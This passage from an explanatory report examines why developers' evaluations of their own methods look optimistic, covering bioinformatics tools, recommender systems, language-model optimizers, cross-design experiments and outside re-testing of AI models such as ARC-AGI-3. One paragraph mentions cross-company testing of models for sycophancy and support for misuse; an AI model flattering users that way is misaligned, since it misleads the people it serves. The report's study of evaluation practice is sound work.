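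| Newer method ranked better | In the paper that introduced it | In later neutral comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| By substudy | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

If new methods were no better than old ones on average, they would win about half of all neutral comparisons. A rate of 64.3% is to be expected if the field makes some progress, since later developers can learn from earlier methods. Optimism is therefore better measured by the difference between the two columns, which is 30 percentage points by paper and 22 by substudy. Real progress can't explain this difference, because both columns cover the same pairs. The lower rate of 83.2% for substudies also shows that developers report some losses, as long as their method wins overall.

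The difference doesn't show whether researchers or journals caused the optimism. Suppose every new method had a 64% chance of winning any honest comparison with an older one, and journals accepted only the papers in which it won. The papers introducing the methods would then show a success rate of 100% and later papers 64%, even though no researcher had tuned or selected anything. The cause hardly matters to a reader choosing a program, because the claim in the introducing paper is too strong either way.

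Some of the drop may also come from careless work in the later papers. The 2013 paper had already suggested extracting neutral comparisons from papers on new methods, and warned that researchers presenting a new method give the older ones little attention. If a team runs both A and B badly, the result is partly noise, which moves the newer method's success rate towards 50%.

Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative and list many limitations. They did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be optimistic. They recorded only which method was better, not by how much. Different papers sometimes used different versions of the same program or different preprocessing. They could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons shared papers and methods. The study also covers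 only one type of software.

In other types, newer software may not be better. Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, collected 68 benchmarks that met the three conditions for neutrality and together ranked 498 bioinformatics programs. A program's age did not predict its accuracy. If newer programs won 64% of their comparisons, newness and accuracy should have a rank correlation of roughly 0.4. The study was large enough to detect much weaker correlations, including those of 0.15 to 0.23 between accuracy and signs of continued work on a program, such as the number of updates and contributors. The number of citations, the journal and the authors' reputation did not predict accuracy either, so users who lack a neutral comparison can't rely on a program's fame instead.

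### Recommender systems

In machine learning, re-evaluations have often found that gains were exaggerated because nobody had properly tuned the competing methods. An early example concerns recommender systems, programs that suggest films or products to users. From about 2016, researchers published many neural-network recommenders, and each paper reported an improvement over existing methods.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending whatever the most similar users had liked, often outperformed six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender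 Systems Research* (2021), Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce 12 of 26 neural methods, and simple methods outperformed 11 of the 12.

The two studies attribute the problem to weak competing methods and the way these spread from paper to paper. Once a paper has reported that a neural method beats an untuned older one, the next team compares its own method only with that neural method. Ten papers in a row can each report a gain while the tenth method is still worse than a simple one that everybody has stopped tuning. The studies provide little evidence about the methods that could not be reproduced, which may have been better or worse than the rest.

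### Optimizers for training language models

The same problem came up again in 2025, in research on optimizers. To train a language model, developers show it text and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments. Most developers have used one called AdamW for years, but since 2023 researchers have proposed many replacements, claiming they would train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Training a large model is very expensive, so even training 1.1 times as fast would be worthwhile.

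Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten alternative optimizers with AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speed by how much training text an optimizer needed to reach a given loss (prediction error). If a new optimizer needs 10 billion tokens (pieces of words) and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

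They spent most of their effort on tuning. For each optimizer, they began with settings similar to those its developers had published. They then varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of text. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best value had changed with scale, then extrapolated from all twelve combinations to the largest models.

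No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the best were only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Speed-up measured by Wen and colleagues | AdamW in the original comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOAP | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 on models of 0.3 and 0.5 billion parameters | Tuned separately |
| Muon | 1.3 at first, 2 in a later study | About 1.3 on small models, 1.1 on the largest | Low learning rate in the later study |
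| MARS | 2 | Below 1.2 on average for optimizers of its type | Low learning rate |
| Sophia | 2 | None of significance below 0.5 billion parameters | Tuned, but on poorly shuffled text |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, explains much of the difference. Several papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues showed that, on a model with 0.1 billion parameters, changing only this setting made AdamW up to twice as fast. Tuning AdamW's learning rate could therefore have produced the speed-up that many papers claimed for a new optimizer. SOAP's developers had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to the later measurement. MARS's developers had already reported, in the first version of their paper, that a higher learning rate improved AdamW considerably.

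Giving every optimizer the same settings wouldn't have been fair either. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps the parameters small) of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that researchers must tune for a strong AdamW baseline, and calls for a comparable tuning budget for each optimizer. It also warns against the reverse mistake of running a new optimizer with AdamW's settings, which makes the new optimizer look worse than it is.

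A team can tune a competing method properly and still weaken it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that their optimizer, Sophia, needed half as many steps as Adam, AdamW's predecessor. They had tuned the competing method's learning rate. But according to Wen and colleagues, the Sophia team's software did not fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW tolerates only a low learning rate on such text. With full shuffling, AdamW could use a much higher rate, and Sophia's advantage disappeared.

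Three of the four people who reported this, Hall, Ma and Liang, had helped to develop Sophia, so on a strict reading they fail the second condition for neutrality. But their involvement makes their result on Sophia more convincing, because any bias would probably have favoured Sophia.

### When careful comparisons disagree

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published a comparison of similar scope, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU hours. On their largest standard models, with 0.72 billion parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon and SOAP. Wen and colleagues had found that Muon and SOAP outperformed MARS, but had not tested AdEMAMix.

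Pagliardini also helped develop AdEMAMix. In *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024) reported that a model trained with it on 101 billion tokens did about as well as one trained with AdamW on 197 billion. A reader can't tell whether this stake affected the later comparison. Its authors tuned all the optimizers and published their code. At least some of the disagreement also has a more ordinary explanation.

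Wen and colleagues point to the batch size, the amount of text that the optimizer processes before each adjustment. The most thoroughly tuned experiments of Semenov and colleagues used batches of up to about 100,000 tokens, while those of Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy information about which way to adjust the parameters, and AdEMAMix and MARS both reduce noise by averaging. The two teams probably chose different batch sizes because they had different hardware. For the larger models, where the batch sizes were closer, Wen and colleagues also used learning rates several times as high and tuned Muon's settings in more detail.

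Researchers also dispute the finding that the speed-ups shrink as models grow. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer on a model with 0.19 billion parameters, then used theoretical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. They therefore suspect that earlier studies tuned the new optimizers, not AdamW, badly on the large models.

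Very small tuning errors can cause such a dispute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the computing needed, because loss falls so slowly as computing increases. In the longest runs on Wen and colleagues' largest models, AdamW reached a loss of 2.752 and Muon 2.748. Their extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss in the one case they checked, so the uncertainty from tuning was nearly as large as the gap between the two optimizers. Qiu and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 160 in those runs, and used smaller batches, so both teams could be right about the conditions they tested.

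Later papers found more conditions that affect which optimizer performs best. In *OmniOpt*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that no optimizer was best at everything and that rankings changed with model size, text length and type of task. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) instead measured performance after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. They found that AdamW overtook Muon once the initial training had used enough text.

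All these studies found that the new optimizers' advantage depends heavily on tuning, and those that remeasured the claimed twofold speed-up found much less. They differ on which optimizer is best.

### Who runs the methods

A researcher with no favourite among the methods may also lack the skill to get good results from all of them. Boulesteix and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which leading surgeons perform one operation and junior doctors perform the other. An expert in method A and an expert in method B might each run both methods on the same data.

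| Accuracy (%) | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run by the expert in A | 90 | 84 |
| Run by the expert in B | 85 | 91 |

If the expert in method A runs both methods, A wins by 6 points, and if the expert in method B runs both, B wins by 6. When each expert runs only their own method, B wins by 1 point, but that lead could come from the expert rather than the method. Having both experts run both methods separates the two effects, and on average the methods score the same. With only two experts, this result might not hold for others.

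It also matters who will use the method. Results from expert users show the best a method can achieve, but a hospital without a specialist needs to know how well it works for non-experts, and inexperience affects some methods more than others. Developers sometimes object that the researchers in a neutral study used their method badly. If ordinary users would make the same mistakes, the results may still help those users choose the right method, though they would underestimate what the developers' method can do.

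Researchers' preferences are harder to detect than a lack of skill. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't verify whether the authors they classed as neutral really were, because they knew nothing about those authors' personal feelings or connections. Readers can learn from a publication list who developed a method, but not whether a researcher has taught it for ten years or shares an office with its inventor.

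### A neutral study with faults of its own

Researchers who favour no particular method still have to make all the choices in an evaluation. One of the largest comparisons of classifiers shows how much can go wrong. Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, tested 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets. They concluded that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were clearly the best family. On average, the best random forest reached 94.1% of the highest accuracy any classifier achieved on a data set, compared with 92.3% for the best support vector machine.

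Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found serious faults in the study, even though it was much larger than the comparisons in the 2013 survey and its authors weren't promoting a method of their own. The study had no held-out data, so the data used to choose a classifier's settings could also affect its final score. It also left out runs that had ended in errors. Its own statistical tests did not show random forests to be significantly more accurate than support vector machines or neural networks.

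Researchers with no preference for random forests can make any of these errors, and the errors may still favour some classifiers over others. A classifier with many settings can gain more from being tuned on the test data than one with few, and a classifier that often crashes gains more when failed runs are left out. A neutral study therefore needs held-out data and a fixed rule for failed runs as much as any other study.

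### Mixed teams and consultation

If nobody is both neutral and expert, a team can include experts with opposing preferences. Boulesteix and colleagues cite a comparison of splines and fractional polynomials, two ways of fitting curves to data, by a team that included experts in each. Each side can make sure that the team runs its method properly and can object to a design that favours the other. This works best with two or three methods, since a team comparing 179 classifiers can't include an expert in each. Even a balanced team may neglect a method that none of its members likes.

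It takes less work to ask the developers of each method to check how the team has installed and configured it. They may spot a mistake that an outsider would miss. But if they see results on the test data and suggest new settings, they start to fit their method to the evaluation, and developers who reply gain an advantage over those who don't. The team can reduce both problems by asking for settings before the final runs and giving every developer the same information and deadline.

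Boulesteix and colleagues suggest that researchers who do have a preference let neutral people choose the competing methods or the criteria. They also suggest blinding, by hiding the methods' names from whoever decides whether a surprisingly bad result needs checking.

### Community challenges

In a community challenge, developers run their own methods on a test set by the organisers, so each method has expert users who did not design the test. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has worked this way since 1994. It tests programs that predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

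1. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they have just measured or are about to measure but have not yet published.
2. The organisers release the sequences.
3. Research groups submit their predicted shapes before a deadline.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

Developers can't tune their protein-prediction programs to the answers, because the answers are not public when they submit. A new round is held every two years with new proteins, so fitting a program to the previous round helps only as far as the improvement carries over. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and these rules made a favourable choice of test an unlikely explanation for the result.

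DREAM, another series of challenges, covers a wider range of problems in biology and medicine. Gustavo Stolovitzky, one of its founders, co-wrote the survey of 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. The competition on leukaemia patients was a DREAM challenge, and its weekly scores left it less protected against overfitting than CASP is.

Challenges have other weaknesses too. The result reflects both the team and its program, so a skilled team with plenty of computing power may win with an ordinary method. Organisers still have to choose the criteria and the ranking rule. Challenges also need fresh data with answers that nobody has published. Protein laboratories produce such data all the time, but in many other fields someone would have to pay to collect it.

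### Why there are so few

In the 2013 survey, papers on new methods outnumbered pure comparisons by 43 to 12. Boulesteix and colleagues attribute this to researchers and journal editors finding comparisons less exciting than new methods, although readers use and cite comparisons heavily. They ask whether anyone would accept a medical literature of small, early trials of new treatments with no large trials to confirm them. Buchka and colleagues noted in 2021 that some journals, including *Genome Biology*, had begun to treat neutral comparisons as valuable research in their own right.

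Such studies are also a lot of work. Researchers have to install other people's software, learn to use it and tune every method as carefully as its developers would, whereas a team with a new method can stop once it has beaten a few competitors. A thorough comparison can also require a lot of computing power. Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models, which few university groups have the computing power to do.

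The people best qualified to do the work are often developers themselves, or may soon become developers. Three of the four researchers who compared ten optimizers with AdamW, for example, later proposed an optimizer technique of their own. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) responded to the shrinking speed-ups in that comparison by developing Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, they report that Muon is 20 to 30% faster than AdamW with Hyperball and about 10% faster without it. The earlier study also gave them a well-tuned AdamW to compare Hyperball with, but they now have a stake in how optimizers perform in future comparisons.

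## Testing a method on its rivals' evaluations

A team with a stake in the result can still give up control of the test. If the developers of the new classifier test it on the data and by the criteria that another team chose for its own program two years earlier, they can't drop hospital 5, because the other team already decided which hospitals to include.

Sometimes a later author tests a classifier by including it as a competing method in a paper about a newer one. The classifier's developers then have no influence on the design, but they have to wait for the paper, and its author wants a different method to win. Developers can also run their finished method on a design that somebody else built. Nießl and colleagues call this an external validation design and suggest borrowing it from a neutral comparison study or from the paper that introduced one of the competing methods.

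A borrowed design only helps if the developers use it once. If they see a poor result, improve the classifier and run it again, they are tuning to the borrowed design as they did to their own. They can also try several designs and report only the most favourable result. If a classifier has a 30% chance of coming first on each of ten published designs, and the results are independent, it will come first on at least one of them 97% of the time. The developers should therefore pick the design before running anything, or report all ten results.

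### The cross-design experiment

Nießl and colleagues tested what happens when the evaluations of two methods for the same task are swapped. They chose two tasks from cancer and gene research and, for each, two recent methods that they had not developed themselves. They first reproduced each method's published results with its developers' code. Then they evaluated each method using the data, competing methods and criteria from its rival's evaluation. Finally, they swapped each of these three parts separately to see which one mattered.

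The first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes by their molecular measurements. Nobody knows the true subtypes, so researchers check whether the groups a program finds differ in something that matters, such as how long the patients survive. The PINSPlus paper had compared its method with three others on 34 data sets, each for a different cancer, by counting the data sets on which survival differed significantly between groups. The NEMO paper had compared its method with nine others, seven of which Nießl and colleagues could run, on ten data sets from the same public collection. It used four criteria, two for survival and two for clinical characteristics such as the spread of the tumour.

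| | PINSPlus | NEMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PINSPlus's design | First, with significant survival differences on 25 of 34 data sets | First, with 16 of 34 |
| NEMO's design | Fourth on one criterion, lower on the other three | First or joint first on three criteria, second on the fourth |

Each cell compares a method with the competing methods in that design, so both PINSPlus and NEMO can come first in the top row. PINSPlus did much worse on NEMO's design, while NEMO stayed ahead of the competing methods on PINSPlus's design. But each beat the other on its own design. NEMO came first on the 34 data sets only because PINSPlus was not among its competitors there.

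NEMO's developers evaluated it by adding its results to a comparison of existing methods that they had published earlier and had intended to be neutral. Nießl and colleagues compare this to preregistration, because the design of the comparison was already fixed. The developers are therefore unlikely to have chosen the design to suit NEMO, but they could still have tuned NEMO to a design they knew well. Its good result on PINSPlus's data is some evidence that they didn't do so to any great extent.

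The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The SFMEB and MBCdeg teams had both relied mainly on simulated data, where they knew which genes differed. SFMEB's developers had used 15 simulation settings and MBCdeg's had used 24. Both teams measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen gene that differs above one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before seeing any results, Nießl and colleagues decided to concentrate on MBCdeg2, the second of MBCdeg's two versions.

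| | SFMEB | MBCdeg2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFMEB's design | First in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every competing method in 10 of 15 |
| MBCdeg's design | Behind every competing method in 17 of 24 settings | Good in most settings, but with failures in some where 55% or more of the genes differ |

These placings use the median AUC over repeated simulations. Three of the four methods, PINSPlus, SFMEB and MBCdeg2, did worse on the rival's design than on their own. However, SFMEB clearly beat its competitors in five of the seven settings in which it wasn't last. In all five, many genes differed between groups, and most of those genes were more active in the same group. MBCdeg2 came second in four of the five settings in which it wasn't last.

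### The data mattered most

For both tasks, changing the data had the largest effect. PINSPlus came first on survival in every combination that used its own data, whichever competing methods and criteria Nießl and colleagues used, but it was among the worst on NEMO's data. NEMO was steadier, ranking first or second on every criterion in six of the eight combinations.

The result for PINSPlus is surprising because its own 34 data sets include all ten cancers in NEMO's design. PINSPlus found significant survival differences for nine of those ten on its developers' versions of the data. The two teams had prepared the data differently, and Nießl and colleagues think this explains most of the gap. NEMO's developers kept the 5,000 most variable measurements of chemical marks on the DNA, while PINSPlus's developers kept between about 20,000 and 375,000 for the same cancers. For one type of lung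 cancer, PINSPlus's version has 110 patients and NEMO's has 341. A paper that describes its data only as "the lung cancer data" from a public collection therefore doesn't identify which version it used, and the choice of version can move a method from first place to near the bottom.

In the gene task, much of the change in SFMEB's rank came from the other methods. On MBCdeg's design, SFMEB's median AUC was about 0.65 in every setting, but its rank ranged from first to last because the other methods' scores varied. It also scored lower than on its own design, where its lowest median was 0.72. Most settings in SFMEB's own design had only one sample per group. Two of the standard competing programs, edgeR and DESeq2, are not meant for such data, so the comparison needed workarounds or an older program in those settings. A design can thus favour a new method by being hard for its competitors.

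The choice of competing methods made little difference in the gene task, partly because the two teams had chosen some of the same ones. Both teams used the AUC as their criterion, so the experiment doesn't show that data always matter more than criteria. In the 288 variants of the survival study, changing the criterion had the largest effect.

Even when two teams choose the same competing method, they may run it with different settings. Both subtyping papers included a program called SNF, but one team let it form up to 5 groups of patients and the other up to 15. When Nießl and colleagues ran both versions on all 44 data sets, the results differed considerably, though neither version was consistently better.

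Rerunning the code also showed that SFMEB's developers had used a software package that sometimes reported 1 minus the correct AUC. This error raised the scores of some competing methods and left SFMEB's unchanged, so SFMEB's lead on their own evaluation design was larger than they had claimed.

### Why a drop is not proof of bias

A method that ranks first in its own paper can only hold its place or fall on a new design, so some drops are to be expected even if every developer was scrupulous. Nießl and colleagues tested only four methods, each on one new design, so they do not generalise from their result. They also say they don't assume that any of the four teams had optimised its design.

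The rival's design may also test something different. PINSPlus's developers had judged it only by survival, so NEMO's clinical criteria may test something it was never meant to do, though this can't explain its poor survival results on NEMO's data. SFMEB's main advantage is that it doesn't need normalisation, a step that makes samples comparable and can go wrong when the data are a mixture of different kinds. Its developers included such mixtures, but the settings from MBCdeg's design did not, so SFMEB got no credit for this advantage. Conversely, SFMEB's settings often contained genes active in only one of the groups, and it isn't clear whether MBCdeg is suitable for these.

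NEMO may have been at a disadvantage as well. It can handle patients for whom a whole type of measurement is missing, and in its own paper it beat the competing methods by more on such incomplete data than on complete data. Nießl and colleagues left out incomplete data because PINSPlus can't use it.

Inexperience with the methods could also have lowered their scores. Nießl and colleagues reused the developers' settings and fixed them before looking at the results. This kept them from favouring either method, but the settings may not have suited the new data. For MBCdeg2, they also tried other values of its main setting, which didn't improve its scores. MBCdeg2 failed outright in some of SFMEB's test conditions because it mistook another group of genes for the unchanged ones. Its developers had already reported the same failure on their own data, so inexperience probably doesn't explain that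 part of the drop.

Later tests of MBCdeg could have benefited from a second simulation design. Makino, Shimizu and Kadota (2023), in *Enhanced clustering-based differential expression analysis method for RNA-seq data*, presented MBCdeg3, which differs from earlier versions only in how it normalises the data. They cited the cross-design experiment as one of several studies that simulate data in which more than half of the genes differ. But they tested MBCdeg3 on 16 settings from their own simulation framework, where it generally did best. Ichikawa and Kadota (2024), in *MBCdeg4*, changed the normalisation again and used the same framework.

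Ichikawa and Kadota believe that MBCdeg4 feeds the wrong kind of scaling factor into the program it relies on, and that this happens to help when most genes differ, nearly all in the same direction. They recommend going back to MBCdeg2 if fewer than half of the genes differ. Since they consider the step technically wrong but it raises the score on their simulations, it may well be fitted to those simulations. Running MBCdeg4 on SFMEB's settings would be a good check, but neither paper reports one.

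### From two methods to many

A two-by-two table can show that methods do better on the evaluation designs from their own papers, but not which method is better, because both designs come from the papers that introduced the methods. Nießl and colleagues point out that the table could be extended to K methods and K designs. An invented example with three methods shows what the larger table adds.

| Accuracy (%) | Method A | Method B | Method C |
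| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's design | 87 | 80 | 78 |
| B's design | 77 | 80 | 73 |
| C's design | 87 | 85 | 88 |

Each method comes first on its own design, so three separate papers would report three different winners. The three scores on the diagonal, where each method is tested on its own design, average 85%, and the other six average 80%. Every method and every design has equal weight in both averages, so the 5-point difference measures the advantage of testing a method on its own design, not method quality or design difficulty.

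A reader can compare two methods on the designs that belong to neither. On C's design, A beats B by 2 points. On B's design, A beats C by 4, and on A's design, B beats C by 2. The order is therefore A, B, C, although C has the highest score in the table. With K methods, each pair has K − 2 such designs, which is none for two methods and one for three. One design is weak evidence if methods' results vary as much between designs as they did in the experiment. A method's advantage on its own design could also be legitimate if its team built it for one kind of data and tested it on that kind.

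Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, propose building such a table for whole fields that rely on simulation. Researchers would first collect a field's published methods, simulation settings and criteria, and run every method on every setting. Then anyone with a new method would run it on all the existing settings and add the results, and anyone with new settings would run all the existing methods on them. If the table already has ten methods and ten settings, adding one of each means filling 21 new cells, while starting from scratch would mean filling 121.

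The prototype by Bartoš and colleagues covers methods that correct a meta-analysis for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly striking results. They list 25 major simulation studies of these methods, most of which tested only a few of the methods available. In 2021, Hong and Reed collected the settings of four earlier studies and ran many methods on all of them. Bartoš and colleagues rebuilt that comparison in a form others can extend and added two newer methods.

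The results for one of these methods, p-uniform*, show why it helps to have several designs. It did about as well as other methods of its type on the settings from two of the four studies, but behaved erratically on the settings from the other two, apparently because some of the simulated meta-analyses contained few or no non-significant results. Its developers had already described this problem. A reader who knew only one of the four designs could have concluded either that the method was about as good as similar ones or that it was erratic, depending on the design.

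The table has to be public for others to extend it, so developers can tune new methods to it. Bartoš and colleagues mention the risk that developers will do this to climb an overall ranking. Newly added settings offer some protection, because nobody could have tuned the existing methods to them. But whoever adds settings can also shift the ranking, by adding several similar sets if each study's set of settings counts equally, or by adding one very large set if each single setting counts equally.

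The people who maintain the table may also have a stake. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, one of the methods in the prototype. The team added several new criteria, including one that measures how informative a significant result is about whether an effect exists, and RoBMA was the only method that did well on it. The criterion is sensible, and the team published the results of the individual runs, so sceptical readers can calculate other criteria.

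### The rival's own incentives

When a later author includes the classifier as a competing method, that author's interests matter as much as the developers' did. Buchka and colleagues counted a paper introducing method C as neutral between two older methods, A and B. But when the same paper compares A with C, it is as biased towards C as A's own paper was towards A. If A loses to C, the reason may be that C's developers left A at its default settings or chose data on which A does badly.

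A paper introducing a new method isn't always neutral between the older methods it tests, either. MBCdeg's developers compared it with three existing programs, edgeR, DESeq2 and TCC. Two of the developers, Shimizu and Kadota, had also helped develop TCC. MBCdeg2 uses TCC's normalisation, and the team generated its simulated data with the TCC software. As the team recognised, TCC could be expected to do well on such data. The paper is therefore weak evidence that TCC is better than edgeR, even though neither was the new method. Readers who use a later paper to compare two older methods should check whether either comes from the same group as the new method or works in a similar way.

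A result that goes against the tester's interest is easier to believe, as with the retest of the optimizer Sophia by some of its own developers. In 2025 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and support for misuse. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It also reported some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and readers have more reason to want a second opinion on that finding because it favours Anthropic. Courtesy could also bias such an exchange, since each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models.

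### Defences for image classifiers

In some fields, researchers test a method by trying to make it fail. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mistake one object for another after someone changes a picture too slightly for people to notice. Many teams have proposed defences against this. Each team usually tested its own defence by attacking it and reporting how often the program was still right, but a team that has spent a year on a defence has little reason to keep looking for an attack that breaks it.

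*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the defences it discussed, even though the developers of each had tried to design attacks specifically against it, which was common practice by then. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as instructive examples, so the count doesn't show what share of all defences would have failed.

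The attackers were not neutral, since a broken defence makes a better paper than one that holds, but this matters less here than in a comparison of accuracy. The developers had claimed that their programs would withstand attacks of a certain kind, and one successful attack of that kind refutes the claim, whoever finds it. Others can run the attack to check that it works. By contrast, SFMEB's poor scores on MBCdeg's simulations don't refute the claim that SFMEB works well on the data it was built for. A failed attack is less informative than a successful one, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

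### What authors have to share

Researchers can run a method on a rival's design only if the rival has published that design in enough detail. Nießl and colleagues looked for papers with public R code that ran without errors and reproduced the published comparison. Most papers didn't meet the code requirements. Many authors had released a program for using their method but not the code for the evaluation, and in other cases links were broken or files were missing. The search was so difficult that the team stopped at two papers per task. They didn't ask authors for missing code, because the selection would then have depended on who replied.

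Even these four papers, which they praise as rare examples of openness, left gaps. PINSPlus's results came out identical except for one value. NEMO's differed slightly, and two of its nine competing methods wouldn't run, one because its source code was available only on request. SFMEB's developers had not recorded the random seed or their software versions. Each method still did well on its own design, so the gaps didn't affect the main conclusion.

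The experiment suggests that a complete release would contain the code for the whole comparison, the preprocessed data, the settings of every competing method, the random seeds and the software versions. The preprocessed data are easy to overlook, but a team that prepared the raw cancer data in its own way might have reached a different conclusion about PINSPlus.

Bartoš and colleagues also want authors to publish the simulated data sets themselves, because the same code can produce different random numbers on another computer or with a later version of the software. They ask for each method's result on every data set, so that others can apply a new criterion or another rule for failed runs without repeating the work. Someone testing a new method can then reuse the stored results of competing methods, which saves computing time, removes the temptation to run those methods carelessly, and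 allows comparisons with commercial software they don't own. Bartoš and colleagues don't require authors to package their entire computing environment, since most statisticians have no training in this and might not take part.

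## Re-testing of AI models by outside organisations

Published code and data do little to help outsiders check a leading AI model's score, because the developer usually keeps the weights (the numbers that determine the model's output) secret. Outsiders can't run the model themselves, so they can only send it questions over the internet and mark the answers.

Several outside organisations routinely re-test AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own benchmarks and combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Artificial Analysis, a company, ranks models by ability and cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly test for dangerous abilities like hacking, often before a model's release.

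### One re-test from access to published score

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize describes the procedure in its testing policy and in its report on the results, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

1. ARC Prize chooses the model and holds the games. Anyone can play some of them online, but the official scores come from games that it doesn't publish.
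2. The developer agrees not to keep any data from the test.
3. ARC Prize writes a configuration file with the model's name, its token limits and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The testing software is public.
4. The software sends the state of a game to the developer's servers, the model replies with an action, and the exchange continues from there. By default the model can't search the web or run code.
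5. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests behind this baseline.
6. ARC Prize publishes the score, along with the cost at retail prices. If it tested the model before release, it does so within 30 days of the release, and sponsors can't delay it.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort and with two set-ups. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up, the "provider adapter", uses the developer's own memory features. For GPT-6 Astra, these preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and summarise long histories.

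| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

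OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%, the highest of the twelve. The six scores with the adapter average 98.3%, so picking the best effort level added less than 2 points, far less than picking the set-up did.

ARC Prize runs each test only once. With the standard set-up, the model did worse at low reasoning effort than with none, and one run per level isn't enough to tell whether this was chance.

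Cost is the obvious reason for not repeating runs. At retail prices, the twelve tests in the table cost about $359,000 in total. The policy limits each run on the hidden tasks to $10,000, but every run in the table cost more. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, testing that model on 55 hidden games had already exceeded the limit, and the foundation planned to introduce a fixed spending cap per game. Such a cap could affect the ranking, because a slow model might reach it before finishing a game it would have won.

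### What the developer's servers may reveal

Every hidden question in such a test passes through the developer's computers. A developer that broke its promise could store the questions, have experts solve them and train its next model on the answers. Interactive games would reveal even more than ordinary questions, because the log of a game the model wins contains a working solution.

ARC Prize requires a data retention agreement from every company whose models it tests, but outsiders can't easily check that a company has deleted its logs. The foundation acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls this set of tasks "semi-private". It also disables web search, because a model's search queries could expose a hidden task.

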